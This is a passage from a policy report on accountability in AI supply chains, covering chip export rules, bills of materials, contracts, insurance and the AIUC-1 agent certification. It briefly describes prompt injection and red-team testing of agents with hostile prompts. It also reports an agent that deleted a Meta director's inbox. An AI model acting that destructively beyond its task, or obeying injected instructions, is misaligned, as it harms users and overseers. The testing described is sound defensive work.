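The rule's legal basis is less certain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider did not ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such services. The government can argue that the rule regulates what happens to exported chips, which is within its existing powers. Nvidia now supports legislation that would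 settle the question.

Governments can also check chip imports and electricity use, a cruder method that does not depend on customers' honesty. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both. A cluster of 750 H100 chips needs roughly a megawatt, including cooling, even if its owner hides its identity and encrypts its work.

### Bills of materials and signed files

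A bank may know who trained a model but not what its payment agent contains. An AI bill of materials lists a system's parts, such as the model and its version, the training datasets, the software libraries and the tools it can use. The list can be long. Brown cites a 2018 study which found that TensorFlow, a popular toolkit for building AI, depended on 97 other pieces of software. A flaw in one of them, a common mathematics library, could make applications crash. A bank with a bill of materials can check it for a faulty library as soon as somebody announces the flaw. Without one, the bank has to ask the integrator, who may have to ask the developer.

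A signed model file lets a buyer check that it has received the model the developer signed. The developer's software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has altered even one of the model's billions of parameters since then, the fingerprints will not match.

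The signature does not show that the model is safe, because it would still be valid if the developer had trained the payment agent's model on faulty grades from its data contractor. The signature also helps only buyers who receive the model file. A bank that uses the model over the internet has to rely on the developer to say which version is running, so it should ask for a version number and a warning before any change.

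A list can also contain false entries. Brown compares AI with the gold trade, where police in Brazil found that illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the technology companies had codes of conduct for suppliers. Similarly, a company in the AI supply chain might list "licensed customer data" because its own supplier said so. To catch such errors, somebody would have to compare a sample of the entries with the original records.

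#### Who should do what?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has written a set of controls in 18 areas and assigns them to cloud providers, model providers, application providers and the companies that connect models to other services. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) tells developers how to apply the controls. Under the guidelines, a developer should audit its choice of training data, its training process and its tests, and keep evidence that links each version of a model to its data and to the systems that use it. With such records, the bank's integrator could find out whether an update had changed how the agent handles late invoices.

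Under the guidelines, every provider should have an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, but the assessors need only be independent of the teams that build and run the system. A developer could therefore argue that its own audit department qualifies, although under ISO/IEC's definitions that would be a first-party check.

Each provider assesses only the parts it is responsible for, and most of the audit instructions are the same for all providers. Dividing the assessment this way avoids duplicated work but can miss problems that arise when the parts interact. The developer and the application provider could both pass their own assessments, and the agent could still split the $45,000 invoice. A company would have to test the parts together, and it would help if the bank named that company in the contract.

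The controls are voluntary. Software can produce much of a bill of materials automatically, so listing the libraries in a new product should take little work. Reconstructing the origin of old training data may be difficult or impossible if nobody kept records. A supplier benefits because it can give the same documents to many customers instead of answering each one's questionnaire. It may worry that a detailed list will reveal trade secrets or show attackers which weak library to target. It can reduce these risks by sharing the full list only with customers who promise confidentiality. Attackers can also often identify common libraries without a list.

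### Contracts and bargaining power

Brown describes a company that makes a tool for finding signs of cancer in lung X-rays. It buys a voice recognition model from a second company so that doctors can dictate their comments. If the model sometimes drops the first word of "no sign of cancer", the hospital will probably notice first. The toolmaker can ask doctors to confirm every comment, but only the voice company can correct the model. As Brown argues, users need information from further up the supply chain and a way to report problems to the supplier that can fix them.

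Separate contracts can arrange this for each link in the supply chain. The hospital might require the toolmaker to correct serious faults within 48 hours, announce updates a month in advance and let an outsider test the tool. The toolmaker can keep these promises only if the voice company makes similar ones. If the voice company allows itself 30 days to respond to a fault, the toolmaker may have to withdraw the dictation feature or break its promise to the hospital. The hospital usually cannot enforce the toolmaker's contract with the voice company, because the hospital did not sign it.

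A small buyer may not get the promises it needs. Suppose the toolmaker pays a large developer $60,000 a year for a model, and the developer makes $24,000 of profit on the sale. If special terms would cost the developer $30,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, it would rather lose the customer. It would accept the same terms from a bank that brought in $2 million of profit. The toolmaker also cannot easily threaten to leave, because there are few other suppliers. Brown warns that small companies that sell AI services directly to the public may lack the power, access or ability to deal with every risk, so a regulator that held them responsible for everything would be asking for the impossible.

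Brown wants regulators to make suppliers share critical information, as Article 25 of the EU's AI Act now does for high-risk systems. Small buyers could also negotiate together. If 50 companies like the toolmaker asked for the same terms, the developer could keep $1.2 million of profit by drafting them once. Large public buyers can help too. The US government buys critical software only if it meets certain security standards, which include keeping accurate records of where the code came from. A supplier that already keeps these records for the government can give them to a small customer at little extra cost.

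Suppliers of scarce goods have much less trouble imposing terms on their customers. Under the November rule, chip suppliers must tell data centres that a licence may be necessary if the use of the chips changes, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Nvidia can require a small cloud provider to install Fleet Intelligence because the provider would struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere. If the same provider asked Nvidia to let an outside tester look for security holes in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could refuse and sell the chips to another customer.

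## Insurers as a source of pressure

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that won't be tested, which gives it more power than a small cloud provider that cannot make Nvidia accept a security test. The insurer may also have to pay for the damage if it overlooks a fault, whereas auditors in Gujarat could earn more by being lenient.

Suppose the integrator of the bank's payment agent wants insurance against claims for wrong payments. The insurer thinks there is a 4 percent chance each year of a $5 million claim, or an average cost of $200,000 a year. If the stop button also cancelled queued payments, the chance would fall to 1 percent and the average cost to $50,000. The insurer could then charge about $150,000 a year less, so the integrator would gain by making the change for $60,000. If the integrator refused, the insurer could keep the price high, exclude that kind of loss or decline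 to insure it.

Pressure from insurers works only if the integrator would otherwise have to pay for the harm. If the contract leaves the loss with the bank's customers, the integrator's insurer has no reason to care about the stop button. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

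Insurance can also make a client careless, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making the client pay part of each loss, monitoring what the client does and refusing claims if the client broke the policy's terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

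### Electrical fires and Underwriters Laboratories

The standard example of successful pressure from insurers is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a Chicago laboratory dating from 1894. Electricity was causing fires, and property insurers were paying for them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the insurers helped to found UL to study the hazards, write standards and certify equipment. Insurers came to treat the UL mark as a sign that equipment was insurable, and governments later wrote the mark into law.

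The nature of the hazard probably helped. Fires were frequent, so bad wiring soon cost insurers money. The causes were physical, and investigators could often find them. A laboratory could run too much current through a sample of wire and see whether the insulation burned. The test was cheap because its result applied to every reel made the same way.

AI agents are harder to investigate. In an article on insuring them, the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent did and why. Tests of agents also go out of date faster than tests of wire.

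Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use it in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* to argue against relying on insurers. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on clients' security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

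### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to do for AI agents what UL did for electrical equipment. The San Francisco startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC wrote a standard called AIUC-1 and offers insurance to companies whose agents it has certified.

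The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover dangers such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC tests the agent itself, while an audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

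Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says AIUC starts by helping the client fix gaps in its policies and software, then tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, the auditor decides whether the client meets the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, says its auditors review code, settings and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it can get a certificate. Both firms sell these audits. The British standards body BSI also audits clients' policies and controls for the scheme.

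AIUC insures clients for up to $50 million each, but only if they hold a certificate, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, obtained both the certificate and the insurance in February 2026. CSIS names no other policyholder. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, claims in Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that leading insurers are confident in the company's approach. Independent evidence is scarce, and AIUC is too new for claims records to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

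Zeltser considers a certificate useful evidence that somebody has tested an agent's specific risks, but he sees several weaknesses. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the client decides what to certify. The payment agent's integrator might submit the part that reads invoices and leave out the part that sends money. In some areas, such as safety, paperwork alone can satisfy a requirement. The client also chooses its auditor, and AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

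AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. It may therefore be reluctant to fail an agent it has just helped repair, since it would also lose an insurance customer. Its founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, which gives it a reason to be strict. But a single $50 million claim would be more than three times what AIUC raised at launch, so other insurers presumably carry most of the risk. The pressure on AIUC to be strict depends on how closely those insurers watch it.

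Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also expects insurers to demand outside checks. He suggests that business interruption insurers could require independent evaluations from clients that rely heavily on AI. AIUC helps fund his institute, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer could charge a company less for having an audit, whereas a court in California would treat the audit only as relevant evidence.

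### Why other insurers exclude AI

Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover its mistakes. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues say that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form and that insurers have not priced it. AIUC, which led their study, sells an alternative to silent cover. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

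Large insurers have nevertheless begun to protect themselves. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that the regulators approved more than 80 percent of these requests. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have applied for AI exclusions. Most used templates from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO that writes technical standards. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

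An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley removes cover for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. AIG told regulators in Illinois that AI claims were likely to increase, but it has no current plans to use the exclusion it applied for, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

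The insurers' main reasons are that they lack data and that many clients could suffer losses at once. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market and found that most answers were based on opinion. Insurers often did not know whether a client used AI at all. Known losses also vary widely. An invented refund policy cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while a copyright settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

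An exclusion also puts pressure on a business, which must then pay for its own accidents. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, and the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect either. Specialist insurers do more to tell them apart. The German company Munich Re, for example, agrees an error rate with its client and pays if the AI system does worse. It tested a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring the tool's performance. Most policies from such specialists cap payouts at between $2 million and $50 million.

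### An illustration: two risks with the same average cost

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks that use payment agents. Some losses come from separate mistakes, such as a wrong account number. Others come from a flaw in a model that all the banks use. The figures below are invented.

| | Separate mistakes | A flaw in the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 5 percent at each bank, independently | 0.5 percent, at all the banks together |
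| Loss at each affected bank | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Average cost per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average cost per bank | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Claims in a bad year | About $7 million | $1 billion |

The insurer could cover the separate mistakes by charging each bank $7,000, for a total of $7 million. It would expect about 50 claims a year, and the number would exceed 70 in fewer than one year in 200. After a few years it would know whether its estimate of 5 percent was right and which banks had more accidents.

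The same premium would not work for the shared flaw. An insurer with $100 million in capital could pay only about a tenth of the claims, and would need roughly $1 billion in reserve to pay them all. If investors wanted 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, each bank would have to pay another $80,000 a year to cover a loss that averages $5,000 a year. The insurer would also have to guess the 0.5 percent chance, since it would probably see no such loss for decades.

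Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which spread them across many clients and countries. This helps less if those clients all use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. They expect private insurers to struggle with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars and to be unable to cover much larger ones. They want insurers to offer more AI cover, but advise insurers to consider excluding losses from failures of the underlying model for now. An insurer that excluded those losses would have good reason to test the integrator's work but little reason to test the developer's model.

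Insurers also struggle to put pressure on developers through the developers' own policies. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than the claims against it. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, so a customer that pays $60,000 a year could usually recover no more than $60,000.

### Compulsory cover and a state backstop

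The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that making insurance mandatory would keep premiums down. If insurance is voluntary, the riskiest developers have the most reason to buy it, which raises the price for other developers.

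A badly designed duty to insure could achieve little, because a developer could pick a lenient insurer or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout, who works at AIUC, therefore proposes a narrow duty that covers only catastrophes and rules out pure captives. He would like a few large developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others to be careful. But if the mutual misjudged a risk, there would be no competing insurer to notice.

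No private insurer could cover the largest disasters, so several proposals add a state backstop. Under the American nuclear scheme, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government is the final backstop. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

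The main objection is moral hazard. An article in Noema points out that a company has no financial reason to care about further harm once the damage exceeds its assets and insurance. A legal cap on liability would lower that threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a safety measure costs a developer $15 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The measure prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth its cost. An uninsured developer with $20 billion in assets would save $20 million a year in expected losses and would pay for the measure. If the law capped its liability at $500 million, it would save only $500,000 a year and would not pay for the measure.

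An industry pool could restore much of the incentive. If the pool paid for damage between $500 million and $20 billion, the measure would save it $19.5 million a year. The pool would have good reason to demand the measure from its members, provided it could inspect their models and penalise any member that refused. The remaining $30 billion of damage would fall on the government or the victims, so the industry would still have too little reason to buy protection that mattered only in the worst accidents. A government that promised to pay without requiring a pool would weaken the incentive much more.

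CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but not use it until there is better data on losses. Its paper also recommends licensing verifiers, an idea promoted by Fathom, which paid for the paper. CSIS points out that nuclear reactors are few and in known locations, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A law creating the backstop would have to define in advance which failures it covers and who decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and did not settle until January 2024.
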